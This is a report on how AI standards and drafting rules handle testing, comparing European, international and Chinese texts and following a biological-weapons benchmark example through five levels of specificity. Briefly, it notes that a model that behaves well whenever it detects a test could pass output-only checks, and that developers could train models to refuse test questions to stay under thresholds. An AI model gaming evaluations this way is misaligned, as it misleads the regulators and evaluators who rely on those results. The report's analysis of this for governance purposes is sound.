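# Why AI standards avoid naming specific evaluations and what that costs

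## Standards, evaluations and how specific a requirement can be

A standard is a document of agreed technical or organisational requirements, issued by a recognised body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards cover the pitch of screw threads, the strength of bicycle helmets and the way a factory keeps its records, and in recent years standards bodies have started writing them for artificial intelligence. Most AI standards require a company to plan tests of its system, run them and record the results, but they rarely name the tests or state what result is good enough. This may not matter much for a spam filter, but it matters more for the most capable general-purpose models. Those tests may need to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the answer can change completely with the choice of test.

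### Who writes standards, and when they bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations that write international standards. Europe has three recognised standards bodies: CEN, which covers most industries, CENELEC for electrical technology and ETSI for telecommunications. Countries also have national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. In *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate advanced AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also count the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a standard-setter, though it is a government agency and much of its work on AI is voluntary guidance. In January 2026, for example, NIST asked for public comments on a draft about testing language models, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated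 Benchmark Evaluations*, referred to "voluntary adoption".

A voluntary standard can gain legal force in several ways. A legislature can cite it in a statute and require companies to meet it. A buyer, such as a hospital or a defence ministry, can make it a term of the contract. The European Union relies mostly on a softer method, the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a harmonised standard, meaning one that supports a particular law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

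People in the field often skip the citation step. adamleonsmith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* points out that a harmonised standard has no special legal status without it. The presumption of conformity is also rebuttable, so an authority can still show that a product falls short. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A company may rely on some other document instead, even an internal one, but it must then make its own case that following the document satisfies the law. These issues all come up during conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body establishes whether a product meets the requirements.

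The presumption of conformity makes vagueness matter more, because if a cited standard sets only a loose requirement for a testing duty, a company that meets it is presumed to comply with that duty. This is still hypothetical for general-purpose models, because the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

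A company must follow a standard's normative text to claim conformity, and drafters mark the requirements in that text with "shall". Informative text explains or advises. A standard can also include a normative reference, a citation that makes another document's content part of the requirement. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC standards list these references in Clause 2. A committee that wanted to require a particular test could therefore describe it in normative text or refer normatively to a document that contains it. Putting the test in an informative annex would not oblige anyone to run it. According to adamleonsmith, the draft European standard on quality management for AI providers deliberately avoids normative references to other standards and links to them in informative annexes instead, which leaves companies free to choose their technical approach.

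### What counts as an evaluation

An evaluation is a defined procedure for measuring what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), defines an evaluation more narrowly as a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others call such a set a benchmark. More commonly, a benchmark is one type of evaluation: a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can use to compare models.

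A test consists of questions and a protocol, which in the Network's account includes the choice of items, the format of the prompts, the way the evaluator queries the model and the scoring of the answers. Two companies can use the same questions under different protocols and get results that aren't comparable. A named evaluation is an identifiable test, with its own tasks, protocol and scoring, that a rule cites by name.

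Tests also become saturated over time, meaning that leading models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly.

Two kinds of examination matter most here. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An interpretability check examines a model's internal activity, as well as its outputs, for evidence of how it works or what its goals are. One reason to want interpretability checks is that a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass an examination of its outputs alone.

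### Five levels of specificity

Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum of requirements that runs from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as one that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. For testing requirements, it helps to divide the spectrum into five levels and follow one example through them.

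The example is about help with biological weapons, and its wording is invented. It uses a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that measures how well a model can troubleshoot complex virology laboratory protocols.

| Level | What the rule fixes | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A testing process | The developer shall plan, run and record tests of its model before release. |
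| 2 | The risk | The developer shall test whether the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. |
| 3 | The kind of method | The developer shall test for this with a human uplift study. |
| 4 | The test and its protocol | The developer shall run the Virology Capabilities Test under a stated protocol and report the score. |
| 5 | The score | The developer shall run that test and, if the model scores above 22.1%, shall add safeguards before release. |

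At level 1 the developer chooses nearly everything, including whether to test its model on biology. An outsider can check that a plan exists, that somebody signed it and that the records match it, so a developer that ran no biology tests could still pass the audit.

Level 2 closes that gap because an outsider can see whether the developer tested for the risk. But the developer still chooses the test. It can choose one so hard that every model fails and report that its model is harmless, or one so easy that every model passes and report that the high score means nothing. An outsider may think either test is a poor choice, but the rule gives them little basis for objecting.

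Two studies from February 2026 show how much Level 3 leaves open, even though it sounds much more specific. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading language models of the time. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with or without models from roughly the same period. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without.

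These results are compatible because one study measured laboratory work and the other measured on-screen answers. So few people finished the laboratory sequence that the trial could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so neither provides much evidence about the current risk. A rule-writer still has a problem, because both are human uplift studies and a company subject to the level 3 rule could run whichever design it expected to give the more reassuring result.

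It could also run a much smaller one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a study in which twenty people drafted plans for reconstructing a virus, ten with Reflection's Beam model and ten with another model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the company says the study was not statistically significant. The Network's definition measures uplift against a "status quo", such as an internet search, whereas Reflection measured it against another AI model to see how much danger the release adds to what people can already get. That is a reasonable comparison, but the choice affects the result, and the level 3 rule leaves it to the company. An outsider can check whether the study had a comparison group, how many people took part and whether the conclusions follow, but most outsiders could not repeat an eight-week trial to see if the result holds.

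At level 4, an outsider with access to the model and the questions can rerun the test, expect to get about the same score, and compare it with other companies' scores. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that published the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, has done this kind of work on a model before its release. How much discretion remains depends on the protocol, most obviously on how it scores refusals. On two related biology tests, SecureBio found that two well-known models declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions, but scored higher than the model under test on the questions they did answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes such a model look ignorant, while excluding them makes it look expert. A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluator works to draw out its best performance, and a developer hoping for a low score has no reason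 to work hard.

At level 4, the company still decides how to respond to the score, so it can report an alarming result and release the model anyway.

Level 5 removes that decision, and an outsider only has to compare two numbers to see whether the rule applies. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1%, the figure used in the example, on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, so the rule would have applied to a publicly released model well over a year ago.

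A precise threshold such as 22.1% makes a rule easy to check but doesn't ensure that the rule measures the right thing. In Hong and colleagues' study, models of about o3's generation made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core laboratory sequence, so the rule might have required safeguards against a danger that was still small. The rule could also miss a real danger. A developer can get under the threshold by training the model to refuse test questions, and in Zhang and colleagues' study 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

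A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean a heavier burden. Running a benchmark can take far less time and money than a laboratory trial with 153 people, so a company that took a level 3 rule seriously could spend much more on it than on a level 4 rule.

Rules at level 5 exist for other products. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe the EU's specifications for medical tests that diagnose HIV or the COVID-19 virus, which set the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople administer the test, the measurements to record and the thresholds for acceptance. Pouget and Zuhdi found that many AI standards, by contrast, concentrate on governance processes, transparency and human control and are vague on technical detail. They also cite a review by the Commission's research body, which examined eight promising AI standards and rated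 every one middling or poor for maturity and level of detail.

Most AI standards stop somewhere in levels 1 to 3. This is odd because, as Schuett and colleagues observe, laws state broad aims, regulations narrow them, and standards are normally the most specific of all. For advanced AI, the same researchers do recommend starting with principles, since safety practices are young and developers know the most about them, but they also want regulators and third parties to closely oversee how developers comply. If both the law and the standard are general, the company whose model is being tested chooses the test. The rest of this report examines why standards bodies leave that choice to the company and what the public loses as a result.

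### Three meanings of "technology-neutral"

The usual explanation for why standards don't name specific evaluations is that standards should be technology-neutral, meaning they should state the required result or property without prescribing a technique, product or tool. Drafting rules also encourage committees to write this way. But "technology-neutral" covers at least three different ideas, and people switch between them without saying so.

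A standard is neutral between kinds of AI if the same text fits a credit-scoring model, a chatbot and a robot. NIST (2026) aims for this with TEVV-Athlon, a testing framework that it announced in August and designed to adapt to everything from statistical models to AI agents. A text that fits every kind of AI can hardly mention virology questions, because most AI systems cannot attempt them. Pouget and Zuhdi argue for less neutrality. They want each technical standard to state which AI technologies and uses it covers, since a test suited to chatbots may be useless for image recognition in cars.

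Vendor-neutral text favours no company's products, whether AI models or tests of them. Guidance can follow this principle less strictly. The Network's guide names two pieces of evaluation software, Inspect and Moonshot, as examples for evaluators to consider. But a normative requirement to use one of them would make every company depend on whoever maintains it.

Neutrality between test methods means that the company may use a benchmark, an uplift study or any other method that answers the question. The level 3 rule in the example is not neutral in this way because it requires an uplift study, but it is still neutral between vendors, since anyone may design or run the study. Similarly, NIST's January draft covers only automated benchmarks of language models and AI agents, but evaluators of any company's models can use it.

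A committee that declines to name the Virology Capabilities Test "for neutrality" could have any of three objections, and each needs a different remedy. If it objects to one organisation owning a compulsory test, a public body could take over the test. That would not help if the committee thinks a laboratory trial is a better method, or if it wants the same standard to cover credit scoring.

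## What current AI standards require of testing

How much of the testing a standard leaves to the company depends on its wording, especially its verbs. European and international standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for permission and "can" for a possibility. A clause on testing that uses "can" therefore doesn't require anyone to test.

### The European standards on quality and risk

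EN 18286 matters most at present. It covers quality management systems, the procedures, responsibilities and records by which a company keeps its products within the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first standard that CEN and CENELEC have published in support of the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October 2026. It is mainly for providers of what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

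Clause 8.4 of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, covers testing. The provider "shall define and document testing plans and test procedures" that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans must contain methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. They must also follow best practice and describe the test conditions so that the tests are reproducible. These requirements are normative, but none of them names a specific test.

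The draft divides the work into verification and validation. In verification, the provider checks the system against specifications it wrote itself. It wrote them to satisfy system requirements that it also drew up, by translating the law into features that engineers can build. Validation should catch any inadequate requirements, because the provider has to show, before the system goes on the market, that they were adequate for the system's purpose.

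Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its requirements for the software must cover accuracy, among other properties, so it defines accuracy as agreement with human recruiters' past decisions, takes a test set from one client's files and sets the pass mark at 80%. The software scores 82%, which completes verification. An auditor may well object that recruiters' past decisions are a bad measure of accuracy, and the duty to validate gives that objection some support. But the clause doesn't give the auditor a better test to cite or a figure to compare with the 80%.

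On the five levels, this clause is level 1 with a little of level 2, because the provider's requirements must at least address accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and a few other properties. Although the clause can require the provider to have a numerical pass mark, it doesn't reach level 5, because the provider picks the number.

The draft has no normative references, so using the other documents it mentions is optional. For example, a provider must have a risk management system, but the risk management standard that the same committee is writing "can be used for this, in whole or in part". For accuracy testing, the draft refers to another standard for further information.

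The committee revised the text after October, so the published wording may differ in detail from the phrases quoted here, but the subject matter is the same. *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, a summary of the published version by the British Standards Institution (BSI), lists verification and validation among the standard's contents. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a July 2026 BSI presentation by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, also lists them and still places them in clause 8.4.

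The type of product determines who reviews the provider's choice of test. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves, but an outside body must examine biometric identification systems. Naderi and colleagues describe a stronger check for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. If the outside body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This gives the outside body some of the discretion over testing, but it does not settle what an adequate test is, and two outside bodies could disagree.

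The risk management standard prEN 18228 (the prefix "prEN" marks a draft) has a separate clause on testing. In the May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the clause covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The draft defines a test plan as a detailed description of the objectives of the tests and "the means and schedule for achieving them". This definition comes from a general software-testing standard and isn't specific to AI. The provider keeps the plan in its risk management file.

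The draft treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider of benefits software might therefore tolerate one wrongful refusal in 10,000 cases and another provider one in 500, and both could conform if each followed the required process and could justify its criterion.

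The provider must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft defines as what people currently and generally accept as good practice. A note adds that this need not include research "still in an experimental stage". A provider could rely on that note to skip a new test, however relevant, until the field had accepted it. The introduction does allow other standards or regulations to require specific methods for a particular system.

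Unlike the quality management draft, prEN 18228 has a normative reference, but following it does not lead to a test. The reference is to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. That draft has three normative references of its own: EN 18286, prEN 18228 itself, and another standard on logging.

### The international standards

Companies outside Europe are more likely to encounter ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. It concerns the organisation more than the product. Its Annex A lists controls, which are measures a company can adopt against its risks. One control is to define and document how the company verifies and validates its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. The company decides which controls it needs and gives reasons for leaving out the others.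 Naderi and colleagues summarise the standard's verification and validation provisions as "Process-level requirements; controls selectable". BSI sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001 and has an interest in companies wanting EN 18286 as well, but the two standards do differ. A company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone having checked the test results of a given system.

Drafters working for the AI Act are not allowed to use this design. adamleonsmith explains that a harmonised standard cannot let the provider make arbitrary decisions, such as picking from a list of controls. This restriction is slightly odd, because a provider following EN 18286 must carry out verification but can still choose every test it runs.

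The ISO/IEC 42119 series is specifically about AI testing, so a named evaluation would most naturally appear there. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard. It adapts the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI. The tester lists a system's risks and then picks the kinds of test that address them. If the training data may contain errors, the tester would choose data quality tests. If the data the system receives after release may stop resembling its training data, the tester would examine how that change affects the model's performance.

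This takes the series up to level 3 in places, because it describes and sorts kinds of test, but the tester still chooses among them. The two normative references, one on test processes and the other on test documentation, show where the firm requirements are. The companion document on test design techniques is not a normative reference, though testers can use it, according to the introduction.

Other parts of the series are more relevant to chatbots. ISO/IEC describe Part 7 as "technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find how it fails. Part 8 covers systems that answer text prompts with text, and it includes requirements as well as guidance.

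ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 covers robustness, or how well a neural network keeps performing when its inputs vary. It lists metrics, including precision and recall, but sets no pass marks. Any pass marks it set would not be binding, because it is a technical report (TR), a type of document that ISO and IEC reserve for information. The list still has practical effects. Naderi and colleagues name TR 24029-1 as one source of the metrics used in BSI's commercial service for testing AI models. A later part of the series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3*, specifies more of the method by providing a statistical methodology for assessing robustness.

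NIST's voluntary draft on benchmark evaluations covers method in more detail than most of these texts, recommending ways to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. If these recommendations were requirements, the draft would be at level 3. Some of its advice also covers protocol details that matter at level 4.

### Where drafters do go into detail

The European draft on computer vision is much more specific. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also known as prEN 18281, has 39 subclauses that each define a metric or a small group of metrics, and most give the mathematics. Another clause matches metrics to tasks such as detecting objects, estimating depth or generating images.

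Some of this detail is needed because metrics with familiar names turn out to be ambiguous. Precision is the share of a system's detections that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is easy to apply to a system that sorts whole images into categories. But a system that detects pedestrians draws boxes around them, so somebody has to decide how closely a box must match the correct one to count. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

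CEN uses a pedestrian-detection example to explain why an evaluator must set out how boxes are matched before calculating F1. Suppose the test images contain 100 pedestrians and the system draws 100 boxes. If 80 boxes each reach an intersection over union of 0.5 with a different pedestrian, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the threshold is 0.75 and only 60 boxes reach it, all three fall to 0.6, even though the system hasn't changed. For each metric, CEN's draft also indicates what the evaluator has to report so that others can compare and reproduce the result.

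Two of the named metrics, the Fréchet Inception Distance and the Inception Score, rate generated images by passing them through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google researchers built. A committee that objected to naming any one organisation's work would have had to leave both out. The draft includes them because people who evaluate image generators use them.

The draft still falls short of level 4. It fixes how to calculate a score and sets requirements for testing resources, such as the size and diversity of the test data, but the provider supplies the images. It recommends, but does not require, that evaluation datasets be "statistically representative" of real conditions. It also gives typical ranges for some metrics, but only as informative material to help people interpret a score, so a provider whose system falls below the range does not fail. CEN argues against a single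 universal metric because finding an object and producing a realistic image are different kinds of success. That is a good argument against using one metric for everything, but it doesn't rule out a pass mark for detecting pedestrians.

For language, EN ISO/IEC 23282 covers evaluation methods in a similar way, and CEN expects evaluators to combine the two for systems that handle both text and images. The general standard on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. DIN, the German standards body, began it as a separate project in August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The abstract in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes planned requirements and guidance for AI systems in every sector. A standard with that scope is unlikely to contain pass marks, because no single accuracy figure would make sense for both a tumour detector and a film recommender.

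### China's pass rates

China, by contrast, sets numerical requirements. In February 2024 its national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, known as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025 and keeps the same design. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but these documents have more force than that label suggests because providers use them to prepare for the security assessment that Chinese regulators expect before a public launch.

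TC260-003 has an annex that lists 31 risks in five groups. The groups cover content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider builds banks of questions around these risks, draws random samples from them and has to reach fixed rates:

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
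|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider must check the safety of answers by human review, keyword matching and a classification model, and the 90% rate applies to each. The main bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. TC260-003 also sets numerical limits for training data. For instance, the provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful.

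These requirements address some problems that the European texts leave open. For example, the third test in the table detects a model that looks safe only because it refuses nearly everything. The sample sizes are also sensible, because with 1,000 questions and a true rate of 90%, chance would usually shift the measured rate by no more than about two percentage points.

The provider writes the questions. The standard sets how many there are and which risks they cover, but not how hard they are, so a company that writes blunt questions can outscore a more conscientious company that writes subtle ones.

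The minimum numbers also let a model fail completely on one risk and still score well overall. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 50 would have about 25 in a sample of 1,000. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5% if it got everything else right. The refusal test might not detect this either. It requires at least 20 questions for each of the 17 risks, which in a bank of 500 means about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still have a refusal rate of 96%. A regulator may accept a good average for embarrassing or unlawful content, but an average would be a poor way to test for help with biological weapons, where the purpose of the test is to detect a complete failure on one risk.

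The Chinese texts name the risks (level 2), prescribe the kind of method (level 3) and set the score (level 5). They only partly cover level 4, because they fix much of the protocol, including the sampling, but leave out the questions.

### How far the claim holds

The table places the texts side by side. "Advice" means that the document contains no requirements on the point, whatever its level of detail.

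| Text | Main requirement or advice on testing | What the provider still chooses | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Define and document verification and validation, if the company selects that control | Whether the control applies, the tests, the criteria | 1 |
| EN 18286 (October 2025 draft wording) | Document test plans with methods and acceptance measures for each system | The tests and the pass marks | 1, partly 2 |
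| prEN 18228 | Plan and report tests, set criteria for acceptable risk | The tests and the acceptable level of risk | 1, partly 2 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Follow set test processes and choose kinds of test according to risk | Which kinds of test, the data, the pass marks | 1, with a menu at 3 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Metrics and methods for robustness | Everything | Advice at 3 |
| NIST's January 2026 draft | Good practice for automated benchmarks | Everything | Advice at 3, partly 4 |
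| prEN 18281 (computer vision) | Calculate and report named metrics in a set way | The images and the pass marks | 3, partly 4 |
| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Build question banks of a set size and reach set rates | The questions | 2, 3 and 5, partly 4 |

In the strict sense, every text in the table avoids naming evaluations, because none requires a company to run a specific test such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

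The vision draft and the Chinese standards are evidence against the claim, often made, that AI is too varied or changes too fast for standards to include technical detail or set numbers. CEN's vision draft defines dozens of metrics by name, including two that depend on one particular neural network. China's committee wrote 90% and 95% into a text that applies to every public chatbot in the country. It was easier for both to be specific because their subjects are narrower than that of EN 18286, which has to fit high-risk systems of every kind. The most general texts in the table are also the vaguest, which is probably not a coincidence.

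These standards all let the company choose the test material, meaning the questions, images or tasks given to the system, and so control how difficult the test is.

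## The drafting rules that keep named tests out

The simplest explanation would be that the drafting rules forbid anything more specific. One way to check is to consider a clause that would leave the company no choice, such as "The provider shall run test X and score below Y." If X is the Virology Capabilities Test and Y is 22.1%, this is a stricter version of the level 5 rule in the earlier example, because a model that scored too high would fail outright instead of needing extra safeguards.

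Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) sets out the drafting rules, and CEN and CENELEC use a modified version of them. Part 1 covers procedure, and ISO (2026) scheduled a new edition of it for 1 July, the first to set common procedures for ISO and IEC. That edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) provides for returning any draft that breaks the drafting rules, so a committee that wanted a clause naming a specific test would have to satisfy those rules.

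### Performance instead of design

The performance principle, in clause 5.4 of Part 2, is the closest the Directives come to a rule requiring technology-neutral drafting. Whenever possible, committees must state requirements "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics", which leaves engineers free to find new solutions. In ISO/IEC's example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while the performance version requires the table to pass stated tests of stability and strength and lets the maker decide how many legs it has.

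By this measure, "score below Y" is a performance requirement, because it leaves the developer free to choose the model's architecture, training data and safeguards. The performance version of the table rule also depends on a test, since nobody can tell whether a table is stable enough without loading it. The principle doesn't forbid "score below Y", though it discourages clauses such as "the model shall have a filter that blocks biology questions".

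The principle is about products, so it doesn't require the committee to leave the choice of test open, even if test X can be seen as a design, one of several ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. The ISO/IEC Directives deal with test methods separately, and recommend specifying only one when several adequate methods exist for the same characteristic. They add that the use of other methods is not a reason to avoid specifying the most acceptable one.

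Clause 5.4 is awkward for the existing AI standards too. Under Clause 5.4, committees should usually leave out requirements on the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the final product, but EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly do the reverse. This is defensible because they are management system standards, so their subject is the company and not the product. Clause 5.4 also allows process requirements where they are necessary, as with pressure vessels, and notes that performance requirements can lead to "complicated, costly and lengthy testing procedures", a description that fits an eight-week laboratory trial.

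Trade law contains the same principle. The *Multilateral Agreements resulting from the trade negotiations of 1973-1979* (1979) applied it to mandatory regulations and voluntary standards together. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, covers the two separately. Article 2.8 applies the principle to governments' mandatory technical regulations, and Annex 3, a code of good practice, applies it to standards bodies. Both apply "wherever appropriate".

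These provisions are meant to prevent protectionism. A country whose carpenters all build tables with four wooden legs could shut out foreign tables by requiring four wooden legs. A named test could work in a similar way if foreign developers had no access to it, but giving them access would fix that. Neither Article 2.8 nor the matching paragraph of Annex 3 addresses whether a rule may name a test. The agreement covers trade in goods, so it may not apply to a model that a company offers only as an online service.

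For international standards, ISO/IEC add their own requirement that committees choose only characteristics suitable for international acceptance. That would exclude a test of whether a chatbot respects China's "core socialist values", but it shouldn't exclude a test of virology.

### Requirements that someone can check

Clause 5.5 allows only requirements that can be objectively verified, and it bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A requirement that a model be "sufficiently safe" would fail this rule, while "score below 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test" would pass easily. Clause 9.4.2 also lets committees set maximum and minimum values. The proposed test-score requirement satisfies these two rules better than most of what AI committees have written.

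Although the verifiability rule favours a precise test when the committee trusts one, it otherwise favours paperwork. A committee may not specify a product's reliability, for instance, unless a known method can verify it "in a reasonably short time". If the members doubt that any test can establish that a model is harmless, they have to leave out any requirement that it be harmless. They can still require a test plan, because an auditor can verify that a plan exists.

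Clause 5.9 lets a standard leave some characteristics for the supplier to choose and declare, which suits complex products that nobody could specify in full. But ISO/IEC call this "not acceptable" for health and safety requirements. Even where they accept it, the standard must specify how suppliers measure the values they declare. The draft of EN 18286 lets providers set their own numerical limits, including for systems that can affect people's health and safety. Its drafters can again reply that they were writing about management, not products, but it would still be hard to cite clause 5.9 as a reason for leaving the test open.

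The proposed clause does need rewording. A document that specifies a test method can only explain how to run the test. The obligation to run it has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulation or a contract. Under the neutrality principle in clause 33.1, the manufacturer, the buyer and an independent body must also each be able to check whether a product conforms. "The provider shall run test X" probably breaks this rule because it assigns the testing to one party. A committee could avoid both problems by writing "The model's score, measured by method X, shall be below Y" and describing method X in a separate document.

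ISO/IEC require a test method to determine unambiguously whether a sample meets the requirement. A method for a biology benchmark would therefore have to specify how to score refusals and how hard the evaluator must work to draw out the model's best performance. This is laborious, but drafters of test methods normally do it.

### Citing a test that someone else owns

A committee could write the whole test into its own document. ISO/IEC allow data sets and code as attached files, and one of their examples is a set of files for checking video decoders. But AI benchmarks usually belong to whoever built them, and a committee would more likely want a normative reference to the owner's document. Clause 10.2 prefers references to ISO and IEC documents. It permits others on these conditions:

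- The committee recognises the document as widely accepted and authoritative.
- The publisher agrees to the reference and promises to tell the committee about planned revisions.
- The document is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory commercial terms.
- Companies can get licences for any patented item they need.

These conditions discourage the clause without forbidding it. Wide acceptance is the hardest condition for AI tests to meet, since a new test doesn't have it yet and an old one may already be saturated. The promise about revisions could also be a problem if the test's owner is a small research group that expects to move on to other work.

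Under Clause 31, committees should describe a product rather than use its trade name, so they write "polytetrafluoroethylene" instead of "Teflon". If only one suitable product is available, they may name it in the text, with a footnote that disclaims any endorsement and accepts equivalent products. Since 2021 they may also name a commercial product where they consider it essential for public interest or public safety, and a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons could plausibly qualify. A benchmark that nobody sells may not have a trade name in this sense. A related rule discourages specifying test equipment from a single manufacturer, and by analogy it would cover evaluation software.

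In exceptional cases, ISO/IEC accept a standard that nobody can meet without using a patented item, if there are technical reasons for it. The patent holder must declare that it is willing to negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it won't, the committee needs permission from the organisation's governing board to continue. Most benchmarks raise questions of copyright more than of patents, and the committee would need the owner's permission to reproduce copyrighted material.

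The only normative references that the rules prohibit outright are documents that are not publicly available. "Publicly available" includes documents that cost money, as long as anyone can buy them on fair terms. The owner of test X can therefore charge for it, but a committee can't list it as a normative reference if the owner keeps it secret.

### Why a secret test is hard to cite

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their questions secret. Publishing a video decoder's test files does little harm, but publishing the questions in a dangerous-capability evaluation lets a developer that wants a low score train its model to refuse or fail them. If the answers spread online and enter a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them. Some questions and answers would also help someone trying to build a weapon.

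In the EU, case law would also make it harder to keep a test secret. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Most concerned toys, and one described how to simulate wear on coated items before a laboratory measures how much nickel they release. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024, the Court ruled against the Commission in case C-588/21 P, finding an overriding public interest in access to the standards.

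The judgment concerned access to documents the Commission holds and did not abolish copyright in standards. But if a committee put a bank of virology questions into a harmonised standard, anyone could ask the Commission for the standard and would have a strong case. The Commission could argue that publication would endanger public security, which is a separate ground for refusal under the EU's rules on access to documents. Even if it won, companies would be subject to a standard they couldn't fully read.

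Publishing the protocol but withholding the questions would solve part of the problem. The published document could meet the availability condition, and a company would know what kind of test to expect. However, the neutrality principle requires that the manufacturer be able to check conformity itself, and a company can't run a test whose questions it isn't allowed to see. Somebody would have to offer the test as a service to every developer on the same terms.

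### Why committees agree on a process

Apart from secrecy, the rules leave a determined committee plenty of room to name a test. The committee's own procedure probably does more than the rules to keep named tests out.

National standards bodies, not companies, vote in ISO and IEC. A draft first needs consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The chair and other committee leaders decide whether there is consensus, and if they are in doubt, a two-thirds majority can be enough to advance the draft.

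The draft then goes to all national bodies for a formal vote. Countries that take an active part in the committee are called participating members. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of their votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, nor do votes against that come without technical comments. If 32 countries vote, all of them participating members, nine votes against will block the draft, even though 23 votes in favour is more than two-thirds.

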